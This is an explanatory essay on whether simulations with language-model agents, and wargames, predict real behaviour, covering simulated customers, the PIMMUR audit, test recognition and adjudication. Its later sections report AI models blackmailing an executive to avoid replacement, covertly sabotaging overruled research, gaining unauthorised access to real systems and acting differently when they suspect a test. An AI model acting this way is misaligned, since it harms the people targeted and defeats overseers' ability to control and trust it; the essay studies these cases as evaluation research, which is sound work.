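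Telling the model how real customers behave did not fix this when Zhou and colleagues tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features of the model's behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with real customers. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters did not solve the problem either. They made the agent look worse than it was, apparently because they could not follow the task instructions.

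*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that replacing only the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points.

The human side of the comparison also has a weakness, because the 451 people were acting out someone else's problem and none of them risked missing a flight. People with a real stake might be more persistent or more upset, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

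### Nearly right one by one, wrong together

Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 would appeal. It simulates them with stand-ins that each have a 95% chance of making the same choice as the real person, so about 50 choose wrongly. If the mistakes are independent, about 30 stand-ins appeal when the real person would not, and about 20 don't appeal when the real person would. The simulation shows about 410 appeals, close to the true 400.

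Now suppose that all the stand-ins run on one model that makes people slightly too accommodating. All 50 mistakes are now stand-ins that give up when the real person would have appealed. The simulation shows 350 appeals, although the stand-ins are still 95% accurate individually. Adding more stand-ins would shrink independent errors as a share of the total, but not this shared one.

Errors in the stand-ins can distort a forecast much more when people influence one another. In a building with ten refused applicants, one might appeal without encouragement, another once one neighbour has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten real applicants would then appeal. But if each stand-in is a little too accommodating and needs one more neighbour to have appealed than the real person does, nobody goes first and the simulation predicts no appeals. If the errors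 were random instead, with each stand-in equally likely to need one neighbour more or one fewer, somebody would still go first three times out of four.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, give this problem its name and describe two forms of it. Small errors can grow as agents pass them on. Alternatively, agents can drift towards the model's default opinion until they reach a consensus that no real group would reach. The second form is easier to overlook, because the results look stable. As a check, they propose measuring how much the variety of opinions shrinks during a run:

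1 − (variance at time t) / (variance at the start).

The measure is 0 if the agents stay as varied as they were at the start and 1 if they all end up the same. Real groups also converge, so the number means little until someone has measured a comparable human group. Taillandier and colleagues have proposed this measure but not tested it.

Little evidence directly compares groups of language model agents with groups of people. In a simulated version of Reddit, early likes and dislikes swayed later users, as they do on the real site, but the simulated users followed others' ratings more than people did. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) describe this example in their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

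### Whether the problems can be solved

Larooij and Törnberg examined 35 studies in which interacting language model agents were supposed to reproduce human social behaviour. Twenty-two of the studies relied mainly on subjective checks, such as whether raters found the agents believable, and 15 of those relied on them entirely. In some cases the rater was another language model. One person classified all the studies. The search ended in March 2025, so newer work may be better.

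The reviewers' own standard is operational validity, a term from the older simulation literature. It requires a simulation to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. If researchers want to know how a change to a social media feed affects what people share, they should compare sharing in the simulation with real sharing. Showing that the simulated posts read like real ones, the first of the four standards, would not help. Reproducing a well-known social pattern may not help either, because the language model was probably trained on the studies that discovered it.

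Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations are too complicated to explain a social process as a simple theoretical model can, and lack the evidence needed to trust them as descriptions. The reviewers still consider them useful as a source of ideas early in research. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) raises the same concern and warns that people may start using unvalidated simulators for high-stakes decisions.

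Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful than the review and call the main problems tractable, though their paper came out before the review's journal version and is not a direct reply to it. They recommend giving models richer information about each person, training them on data from human studies, and prompting them to predict as experts instead of playing a role. They also want researchers to publish simulated predictions before collecting the human data, so that the model could not be reproducing results from its training data.

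Later results partly support them. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including exaggerated effects and lost variety, and found that interviews and surveys removed about half of the typical distortion. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers removed about 69%. Neither method eliminated the models' tendency to choose whatever earns the most. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both papers, has a stake in the answer because he is a founder of Simile, which sells simulated people and which Huxiu values at $2 billion.

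The trained model's success also depended on learning from other people's answers to the same questions it had to predict. The agency will have no such answers about life under its AI system, because the system does not exist yet. The hopeful view may well be right about established questions, for which human data keep accumulating, but a new institution would still have little data to train a model on.

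### The agency's caseworkers and applicants

The agency has only five caseworkers, so it can test them directly instead of simulating them. With their consent, it could mix 200 wrong refusals by the AI agents into their ordinary work, leave the files unmarked, and count how many they correct. Suppose they correct 80, or 40%. If the files were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 47%, above the 25% needed to make the second review worthwhile. The result would be less certain than that because it comes from five people with similar habits, but it would still be better evidence than any number of simulated caseworkers could provide.

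Applicants are harder, because there are thousands of them and the agency wants to know how they will behave under a system they have never met. It could start by testing the stand-ins on a past change. Suppose it moved its appeal form online two years ago, and the share of refused applicants who appealed fell from 40% to 30%. The designers could build stand-ins using only information from before the change, show them both forms and compare their appeal rates with the real ones. If the stand-ins' rate fell from 40% to 15%, they would have predicted the right direction, but a drop 2.5 times too large. The agency could then give some weight to the direction of the stand-ins' response to AI decisions, and very little to its size. It should repeat the test on other past changes if it can, since one success might be luck.

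Simulated applicants can still help the agency find faults in its agents if the designers correct for how cooperative they are. Otherwise, they would probably send every document at once, and the agency would never see the claims that stall when documents arrive in batches. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The agency should include former applicants in that second group, some of whom found the process difficult the first time.

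None of this would yet justify the figure of 240 wrongful refusals per 10,000 claims, which assumed that 40% of the people affected would appeal. The agency cannot assume it knows whether its simulated appeal rate is too high or too low. The rate would be too low if the stand-ins were too agreeable, and too high if they pursued every dollar, because some real people give up money they are owed when they are tired of filling in forms.

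## Agents that recognise the exercise or are told its result

People also behave differently in simulations. Rubel reports that wargame players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in a real war, and gives three reasons. Nobody dies in a game. No subordinate commanders protest when a player puts them in needless danger; in Cold War games, the American side often lost its amphibious groups because players had left the ships exposed. A game also ends at a set point, so players don't have to plan for what comes after.

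Leaving out subordinates or any future after the run can affect a language model's behaviour even if the model does not recognise the exercise. If a simulated benefits office has no caseworker who must deal with the consequences of a hasty refusal, nobody will complain about it. If the prompt states when the run ends, the agents have less reason to leave the files in good order. The deadlines in Payne's games may have had this effect on GPT-5.2. A designer can address both problems by adding the caseworker and concealing when the run ends.

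The absence of real lives is harder to fix because its effect depends on what the player believes. A model may notice an odd company name, or a crisis with only one way out, and infer that nothing is at stake. It is unclear whether the model would then behave better because it expects somebody to grade it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

### Three different faults

Suppose the agency's simulation shows AI agents copying one another's wrongful refusals. An agent might have noticed that every applicant had a fictional phone number, and taken less care because no real household would lose money. It might have recognised a classic conformity experiment and acted as people do in those experiments. Or its role prompt might have contained a line such as "like most busy staff, you tend to trust your colleagues' notes".

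In these cases the agent recognises that it is in a test, recognises the theory under test, or follows an instruction in its prompt to produce the result. Each problem needs a different remedy. More realistic files would make the agent less likely to suspect a test, but they would leave the instruction in the prompt. Deleting the instruction would not stop the agent from recognising a textbook experiment.

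Psychologists have long had similar trouble with human subjects. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) cites a 1959 study by Martin Orne in which the expected effect appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. A language model's training data probably describes far more experiments than any of Orne's subjects had read about.

### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (September 2026 version) examines 576 simulation studies from 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles.

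| Principle | What it requires | Studies that comply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4 |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures that the researcher supplies | 92.6 |
| Memory | Agents keep information from earlier rounds | 83.5 |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7 |
| Unawareness | Models cannot identify the experiment from its instructions | 37.7 |
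| Realism | Researchers check the results against human data, not only against a theoretical model | 36.1 |

Fourteen studies met all six principles, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one. The percentages exclude studies that did not report the relevant details. Researchers may be less likely to report a weakness, so true compliance is probably lower.

The principles apply to studies that draw conclusions about human society, and the paper exempts research on how a group of machines behaves. The agency therefore doesn't need to give its 20 AI agents different personalities, because the real ones will not have them. It can also keep an instruction that steers the agents if the real role prompt will contain the same instruction. Recognising the exercise is still a problem for agents that play themselves, because a simulation may contain signs of a test that the real office will not.

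To measure recognition, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to name the phenomenon under study. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. However, the question suggested that the instructions might replicate a social experiment, a hint that an agent doesn't receive during a run.

The rate also varies widely by subject. The models identified about 95% of simple bargaining games, in which players divide a sum of money, and 62% of simulated markets. They identified only 25% of open-ended societies like the 2023 town, but that category contains at most ten studies. Simulations that resemble a working institution may therefore be harder to recognise than famous laboratory games.

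In an earlier pilot, five older models had recognised 50.8% of the experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* takes the increase as evidence that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the pilot used a different set of 39 papers, which may explain some of the increase. Testing the older models on the new set would show how much of it is due to the models.

The same six models also judged whether each prompt steered agents towards the result, and on average they flagged 50.6% of prompts. They disagreed widely, from 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 72% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was 0.49. If a model and a person each flag half of the prompts, they would agree by chance half the time, so a kappa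 of 0.49 means that they agree on

0.5 + 0.49 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.745,

or about three prompts in four. The models often objected to descriptions of an agent's personality, which the human judges accepted as a legitimate way to make agents differ. The figure of one half is therefore a rough estimate, and may be too high.

### Five experiments run again

A prompt that looks faulty may not have affected the result, so the researchers repeated five published experiments and tried to remove the faults. They chose experiments whose code was public and which broke either Minimal-Control or Unawareness, so the five are not a representative sample of the 576.

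| Experiment | Main change | Original version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news spreads among 30 agents | Delete an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% believe it at the end | 32.8% believe it |
| Three agents become friends or enemies | Hide the others' relationships and let the agents talk | 60.7% of groups are "balanced" | 34.4% are balanced |
| A message passes along a chain of 15 agents | Delete the words "as accurately as possible" | Meaning fades slowly | Meaning fades faster |
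| An agent learns that others chose a different answer | Replace the list of answers with a conversation | Odds of switching are 1.54 times as high | Switching is less common |
| Newcomers choose friends in a growing network | Replace the number of friends each member has with conversations | A few agents become very popular | The same |

The fake-news and message-chain experiments give the clearest evidence, because the researchers changed only the instruction. The original fake-news prompt told agents to favour information that matched their existing beliefs, and agents repeated this in their reasoning. When the researchers removed that instruction, agents often asked for independent verification, and the share who believed the news fell by 23 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 35). The share fell by 16 points in a repeat with reworded prompts. The instruction therefore produced a large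 part of the effect, but a third of the agents still believed the news without it.

In the message chain, deleting the request for accuracy made similarity to the original message fall by about 0.011 more per retelling, on a scale where 1 means identical. Chains without the request did not differ significantly from chains in which researchers told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible.

The experiment on friends and enemies tests a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider. In the version used here, relationships among three people are balanced if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. The original prompt listed who liked whom and asked whether the agent's opinion of another agent would become positive or negative. All six audit models recognised the theory, and agents often cited Heider in their reasoning. In the new version of the experiment,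 agents had personalities and had to work out the others' relationships from conversation. An agent with two friends who disliked each other usually remarked on the tension and stayed friends with both.

Letting agents express their opinions in natural language made almost no difference by itself. A version that added personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 points, and a version that also concealed the theory lowered it by 26. The larger drop does not establish that agents had produced balance because they knew the theory, since the concealment also removed the list of relationships. An agent that has to guess who dislikes whom will apply Heider's rule less reliably even if it does not know the theory. A better test would keep all the information and disguise the theory, for example by describing three firms that may or may not trade with one another.

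The experiment on switching answers has the same weakness. If half the agents switched in the original version, odds 1.54 times lower would mean that 39% switched in the new one. But a conversation conveys others' opinions less clearly than a list does, so agents might follow the group less even if none of them recognised the experiment. The researchers also told the other agents in the conversation which answer to favour.

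The network result held up when the experiment was redesigned to remove the clues that made it recognisable. In the original design, newcomers saw how many friends each member had, and a few members became far more popular than the rest. The number of agents with k friends fell roughly in proportion to k^−α, with α = 1.90. In the new design, newcomers talked to every member and chose friends from their impressions, which gave α = 2.13. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.37 to 0.84, so the two exponents are statistically indistinguishable. The new design also didn't need to shuffle the agents' names, which the original did because the model preferred some names to others.

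According to the paper's abstract, the reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse", but its figures for belief, balance and switching mostly show them weakening. Four of the five experiments are also reported as using older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini), so they cannot show how much recognising the exercise affects the models that are best at it.

### Acting on a scenario that seems real

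None of these reproductions changed only what the agent believed about its situation. Studies of AI systems in fictional companies come closer to testing the effect of that belief. In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models as an email agent that learns from company messages that an executive will have it replaced that afternoon and that the same executive is having an affair. Nobody told the models to use blackmail, but the designers closed off other options. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the chief executive and the board were unreachable. The scenario had two of the features that Rubel blames for aggression in games, since nobody could object and the agent had no future beyond that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

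In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the research team's finding that Claude used blackmail 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that the situation was a test.

This is the opposite of what Rubel saw in officers, who took more risks because the war was imaginary. It is only a correlation, because the model sorted its own runs into "real" and "test". Perhaps when the model reasons more carefully, it is more likely both to notice the artificial details and to reject blackmail. In that case, its belief about whether the scenario was real would predict its behaviour without causing it.

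Later work found no clear pattern. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI agent at a research laboratory objects to an experiment and its manager overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suspected a test (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). One run more or less would change either figure by about ten percentage points. Lynch and colleagues say that the comparison does not show that suspicion caused the sabotage. They also note that the only model that often sabotaged the work covertly was the one that most often suspected a test.

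### When the "simulation" was real

Agents have also been told that they were in a simulation when they had access to real systems. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

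At first Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged evidence that it was acting on real systems in only about 1% of its steps. When researchers later showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it admitted the possibility in as many as 88% of its answers, but it hardly ever did so later, when it had more evidence.

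A model's stated belief about whether a situation is real may therefore depend partly on what it has already decided to do. This is a problem for every study that sorts runs by stated belief, because the decision to act could produce the belief. Rubel describes similar behaviour in human players, who often "fight the scenario" by criticising the game's storyline or the forces it gives them, to protect themselves in case they lose.

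Anthropic's researchers also went back to points in the record, edited the text in front of the model and let it continue. At one decision point, when the text included signs of a real system, Mythos 5 said that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of continuations.

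Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated access as permitted. Further evidence that the company was real only reduced the share of continuations in which the model acted against it from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and a more forceful notice from the operator reduced it to zero.

Because the researchers chose what each model read, these results show whether the added text caused a change in behaviour. They are less informative about new tasks, since each continuation began partway through a record of earlier actions, and the effect of a reminder depended on where it appeared in that record. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

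Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as an actual simulation and ran it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the setting was fake. This resembles the behaviour of Rubel's officers, who were bolder because no lives were at stake, but it is again a correlation. The models were right that the setting was fake, so these rates are weak evidence of how often they would do harm if they had good reason to think it was real.

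Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted the incidents. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined conflicting signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic also suspects a more general cause. Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, so a model that is unsure whether a situation is real may tend to assume it isn't. If so, a model could act as boldly in a real deployment as it does in a simulation, and making the simulation more realistic would not fix this.

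### An agent that can always tell

If the benefits agency's AI agents could always distinguish the simulated office from the real one, their conduct in the simulation would put no limit on their conduct at work. If they wrongly refused 1% of simulated claims, the real figure could be zero or 10%, so the simulation could not support any estimate of real rates. Runs in which nothing went wrong would lose even the modest value they have now.

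Directional claims would fail too, unless recognition changed the results of both arrangements in the same proportion. Suppose the agents are careful in the simulation and wrongly refuse 1% of claims with or without a second review. If caseworkers correct a quarter of the mistakes, review reduces wrongful refusals to 0.75%, and the agency adopts it. In the real office, the agents wrongly refuse 3% of claims without review. With it they become less careful and refuse 4.5%. The caseworkers still correct a quarter, which leaves

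4.5% × 0.75 = 3.4%.

The simulation recommended review, and review made the office worse.

Even if agents recognise the exercise or are told its result, a simulation can still partly show what is possible in a real deployment. If a simulated agent finds a way to close a file without issuing a decision, the model is capable of finding it, and a real case system that works the same way would allow it. We still wouldn't know whether a real agent would ever do it.

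A simulation's explanation of why agents behaved as they did would still hold if they recognised the exercise, provided the cause lies in the software. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues simulated, agents sometimes ordered before the harness had shown them their messages. An agent cannot act on a message it has not seen, whatever it believes about its surroundings. But if agents in the simulation ignore a warning because they expect a colleague to deal with it, agents in the real office might behave differently.

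Agents that stand in for people would be less affected by recognising the exercise. A model playing an applicant can recognise it and still predict accurately what applicants do. GPT-4 predicted the results of experiments well when researchers openly asked it to. For these agents, recognition matters only if it makes their answers less like people's, which the agency can check against human data.

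Real agents cannot always tell. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, labelled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. Partial recognition still leaves a wide range of possible results. Let q be the share of simulated claims in which the agent recognises the simulation, a its rate of wrongful refusals in those claims, and b its rate in the others. The simulation shows the mixture

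m = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

If m is 2% and q is 60%, b could be between 0% and 5% (2% / 0.4). The agency wants to know b, but it would repeat the weakness of the 2025 study if it sorted the claims by what the agents say about their surroundings.

The agency could instead run an experiment in which half of the simulated claims, chosen at random, contain obvious signs of invention and the other half look as real as the designers can make them. If the agents refuse more claims in one half than in the other, recognition affects the result and the agency should distrust its forecast. Equal refusal rates would be only mildly reassuring, because Mythos 5 ignored strong hints and changed its behaviour only when the text left no doubt. The agency could therefore add a third group of claims that state plainly that every decision will take effect.

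The agency should also compare the simulation's prompts with those in the real office, line by line. If the real agents will be instructed to check income strictly, the simulated agents should be too. The prompts for simulated applicants need a different check, because real applicants have no prompt. If designers write in an applicant's prompt that refusals usually discourage people, they partly determine the appeal rate themselves.

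## How the referee shapes the outcome

Designers also influence a simulation through the rules for what happens after somebody acts. When a refused applicant in the simulated benefits office appeals, the designers could use a fixed percentage, a program, or a language model that reads the file to decide whether the appeal succeeds. Wargamers call this step adjudication, and they have disagreed about how to do it since the nineteenth century.

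### Fixed rules and free judgement

In the 1820s, umpires of Kriegsspiel, the Prussian army's wargame, settled each clash with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgement instead because the rules took too long to apply. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes the modern definitions from a US Naval War College handbook. The last column applies them to the benefits agency.

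| Method | How the adjudicator reaches a result | Appeals in the simulated office |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Applies rules and data fixed in advance | Half of all appeals succeed, chosen at random |
| Semi-rigid | Starts from the result under the rules, but may change it | A program proposes a result, and a model may change it if it gives a reason |
| Free | Uses professional judgement and experience | A model reads each appeal and decides |

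Rubel thinks the outcome of a rigidly judged game can be meaningful evidence. If the rules represent war well, an analyst can trace the outcome back to the decisions that caused it. In a freely judged game, the umpires sometimes choose the outcome first. For example, the sponsors may need a certain situation by the third day, so the umpires invent plausible battles that lead to it. Rubel concludes that such games can reveal relationships and flaws in a plan, but cannot show "who would win".

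He illustrates the danger with two imaginary games in which several ships of a new type sink. In one, the umpires decide the losses by carefully assessing the ships' defences. In the other, they sink the ships on purpose to see how the staff report the losses. An analyst who combined the results would seem to have strong evidence that the ships are vulnerable, even though only the first game tested this.

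Rigid rules are no safer if they are wrong, and a wrong rule can be hard to find. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) describes a large game for students at US war colleges, in which a RAND computer model calculated the results. The American side's air commanders kept complaining about those results. The staff investigated and found that the program gave American aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. Programmers had written that rule before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles were introduced, and nobody had updated it. Writing in *War on the Rocks*, wargamers at the Naval War College therefore reject the idea that more technology necessarily makes a game more rigorous.

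Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that adjudicators are "dominant players" rather than impartial controllers. The adjudicator decides what every player's actions achieve, and all the players then react to those results. Adjudicators have this influence even when they don't favour a side. Downes-Martin therefore recommends analysing their behaviour in the same way as the players'. He adds that the usual methods break down on new problems for which nobody has much experience or data, which would include an office run by AI agents.

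### Midway, Global 2000 and Millennium Challenge

Umpires who overturn a result may be protecting the game's purpose or somebody's plan. To tell which, it helps to ask whether they would have made the same change if it had hurt the other side, and whether the final report still takes the original result into account.

In 1942 the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet war-gamed its coming attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. In the game, American bombers from the atoll sank a Japanese aircraft carrier, and the umpires brought it back. Rubel defends this decision, which historians often cite as a sign of overconfidence. The bombers were flying level, a method that had rarely worked against ships, and only a very lucky roll of the dice had sunk the carrier. The umpires were trying to stop one roll from deciding a game about capabilities. This is a good reason for the reset, but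 we can't infer from it whether they would have cancelled an equally lucky Japanese hit.

Rubel objects more to how the planners handled a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the raid on Midway. They seem to have ignored it, and did not even order more searches in that direction. In the real battle, American carriers did surprise the Japanese fleet, which lost all four of the carriers it had sent to raid the atoll. The serious fault was therefore that nobody adjudicated the question. Rubel's source for the games is a 1955 book by the Japanese naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida, so the details depend heavily on one man's account.

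The 2000 Naval War College game whose report praised fast command was part of the Global War Game series. The experts who let the American side strike first were working for Control, the team that ran the game. Designers often simplify a game's politics so that the fighting they want to study can begin. That is defensible if they want to know how a military staff would use permission to strike first. But the game could not show that fast command would win a real war, because the referee had supplied the permission. This criticism rests on Rubel's own assessment as an observer.

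Millennium Challenge 2002 was a much larger exercise, meant to assess new ways of fighting. It involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations, according to the *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. General William Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, promised beforehand that it would be "free play" and that the opposing force could win. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) reproduces his remarks.

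Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force. He attacked 16 American ships with cruise missiles from patrol boats and converted civilian craft, and sank the whole simulated fleet in a day, according to OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) says the battle group lost in ten minutes. The organisers then refloated the fleet.

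There were good reasons for the reset. Ending a $250 million exercise at that point would have left thousands of people with nothing to test. A blog post, *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), adds that anomalies in the exercise had left the ships mostly defenceless and in a place where they would not normally have been. Van Riper himself had expected a reset, according to OODA Loop.

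The later restrictions are much harder to defend. Controllers ordered Van Riper's force to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and not to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (August 2002) discusses limits to free play that could affect the evaluation of the new concepts. The command that ran the exercise acknowledged in its postmortem that the restrictions had scripted the ending and ensured an American victory.

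Refloating the ships gave the Americans another chance, but it did not by itself stop Van Riper from sinking them again. The exercise was supposed to test the Americans' methods, but the restrictions limited what Van Riper could do against them, so the American victory is no evidence that those methods work. The original sinking is still some evidence that small boats can overwhelm a modern fleet, although weaker evidence if the ships were out of position.

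### The adjudicators in a simulated society

In a simulated society, several pieces of software usually share the referee's job. A narrator model may describe what happens. Simulated tools return the results of agents' commands. In OpenAI's replay study, errors in the environment caused most of the worst forecasts. Scoring code determines which results count, and if it counts only wrongful refusals, it will miss claims that never receive a decision. The environment also has rules about who sees what, and when.

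Snow Globe, a program for open-ended wargames, is an early example of a narrator. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) uses it to simulate two imaginary countries disputing a province. Language models play the two leaders, and each writes a plan without seeing the other's. Another model, called the control, receives both plans and is told to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the following months. Designers can add the sentence "Include unexpected consequences", so that events such as riots occur without anyone planning them.

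Hogan and Brennen ran 20 games, each with a single one-year turn, for every combination of the leaders' personalities. Two leaders who wanted to avoid war at all costs ended up in armed conflict in 1 of the 20 games. A peaceful leader and an aggressive one did so in 4, and two aggressive leaders in 14. Hogan and Brennen conclude that repeated games can show causal links between personalities and outcomes, but warn against relying on the raw probabilities.

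The control model decides whether each pair of plans leads to fighting. With a different control model, the same plans might have led to 8 wars instead of 14. The control model also made mistakes, sometimes inventing plans that the leaders had never proposed. A researcher could measure its influence by saving the plans and giving them to several control models.

Rules about visibility and timing are easier to overlook. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, describe each step of a simulation as a loop:

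1. A visibility rule determines what each agent observes.
2. A scheduler picks the agents that may act.
3. Those agents choose their actions.
4. The agents' memories and beliefs change.
5. A transition rule turns the actions into a new state of the environment.

The agents' own choices enter at step 3. The designers have to supply the visibility rule, the scheduler and the transition rule, and they often do this through prompts and the order of turns, without much thought. Li and Tao argue that these design choices can dominate the results. Their position paper reports no new experiment and concerns agents that stand in for people, but agents that play themselves face the same problem. For example, Paliskara and colleagues' agents placed group orders before reading their messages.

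A prompt can also work as a visibility rule. Designers often announce a new policy by describing it in every agent's prompt. Li and Tao point out that this confuses whether information exists with whether people are aware of it. If every simulated applicant's prompt mentions the right to appeal, the designers have assumed that every applicant knows about it, even if it is printed only on the back of the refusal letter.

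Some researchers worry that explicit rules would bring back the rigidity of older simulations, with the language models merely adding a story to results the rules had already fixed. Li and Tao accept that this can happen, but reply that designers who leave out explicit rules still make assumptions and hide them in prompts and software, where nobody can test them.

Human games have the same trouble with timing. Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022), in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*, report a discussion of a Cold War game in which the team playing the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons. The team had written the order in advance as a contingency, and the controllers never asked whether it still wanted to go ahead. One participant in the discussion suggested that the game's mechanics may have caused the strike, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.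 Designers of a simulation face the same problem when a language model agent writes "if they attack, we will retaliate." Their transition rule can carry out the threat automatically or ask the agent again when the attack comes.

### The same actions under different referees

Epstein measured how much the referee matters by replaying the same actions under several referees. The actions came from a game about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven roles, including the AI lab, investigators and a regulator, took 42 actions per game, for a total of 378 over nine games. All the actions followed a fixed script, so no player could react to a ruling.

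For each action, the player stated its chance of success and gave arguments for and against it. The adjudicator turned this information into a target number and a modifier. The action succeeded if

roll of a 20-sided die + modifier ≥ target.

Under the original rules, the target was

(100 − stated percentage) / 5 + 1,

and the modifier was the number of arguments for the action minus the number against, limited to 3 either way, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

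Suppose a player claims a 60% chance of success, which sets the target at 9. The die shows 10 and the modifier is 2, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged such an action freely, it set the target at 12 with no modifier, so the same roll of 10 failed. Epstein kept every roll the same, so any change in the result had to come from the adjudicator.

He compared four methods. The rigid method used the rules alone. In the semi-rigid method, a model started from the rules and could adjust the numbers if it gave a reason. In the free method, the model set the numbers itself and treated the player's stated chance as just another claim. The last method took the median of separate estimates from four models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6).

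About six weeks later, Epstein had Opus and Gemini judge the same actions again. The table shows the percentage of results that changed even though the model, the method and the dice were the same.

| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | 13.5 |

A judge that starts from a rule is unsurprisingly steadier, but the size of the difference is informative. If a judge decided 32% of the actions by coin flip and always decided the others the same way, a second run would change 16% of the results. Updates to the models during the six weeks could also explain part of the change.

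The choice of model mattered less. Under free judgement, replacing Opus with Gemini changed 17.5% of results, but two equivalent judges would still have disagreed on about 14.7% because each is inconsistent. That leaves about 3 percentage points for the change of model, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

### Why the totals look stable

The panel changed the results of 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes mostly offset each other, the number of successes rose only from 271 under the original rules to 279 under the panel. A researcher who checked for bias by comparing success rates would have missed most of the changes.

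The totals sometimes reflect more of the changes to individual results. When Gemini judged freely, it changed 44 results and successes fell by 20, from 72% of actions to 66%.

Changes that cancel out in the total can still overturn a conclusion that depends on particular actions. The game's original report had four findings, and Epstein counted the rulings behind each. The last column gives the range across six AI adjudicators, using only each one's first run.

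| Finding | Rulings behind it | Games that show it under the original rules | Games that show it under AI adjudicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 | 9 |
| The lab gives outside investigators access to part of the incident | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators name a weakness in their own evidence | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 |

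Epstein ran four combinations of judge and method a second time. The number of games in which the next generation of agents resumed the work changed in all four, rising in one and falling in three. The number of games showing the finding about release conditions changed in only one, from nine to eight.

Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind a conclusion before trusting it. This is sensible, but four findings are too few to establish a general rule, and the finding with 11 rulings was more stable than the one with 15. It also matters how close each ruling is to going the other way.

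The models' answers were no help in identifying which rulings were fragile. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. How widely the members disagreed also had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the panel's ruling differed from the rules.

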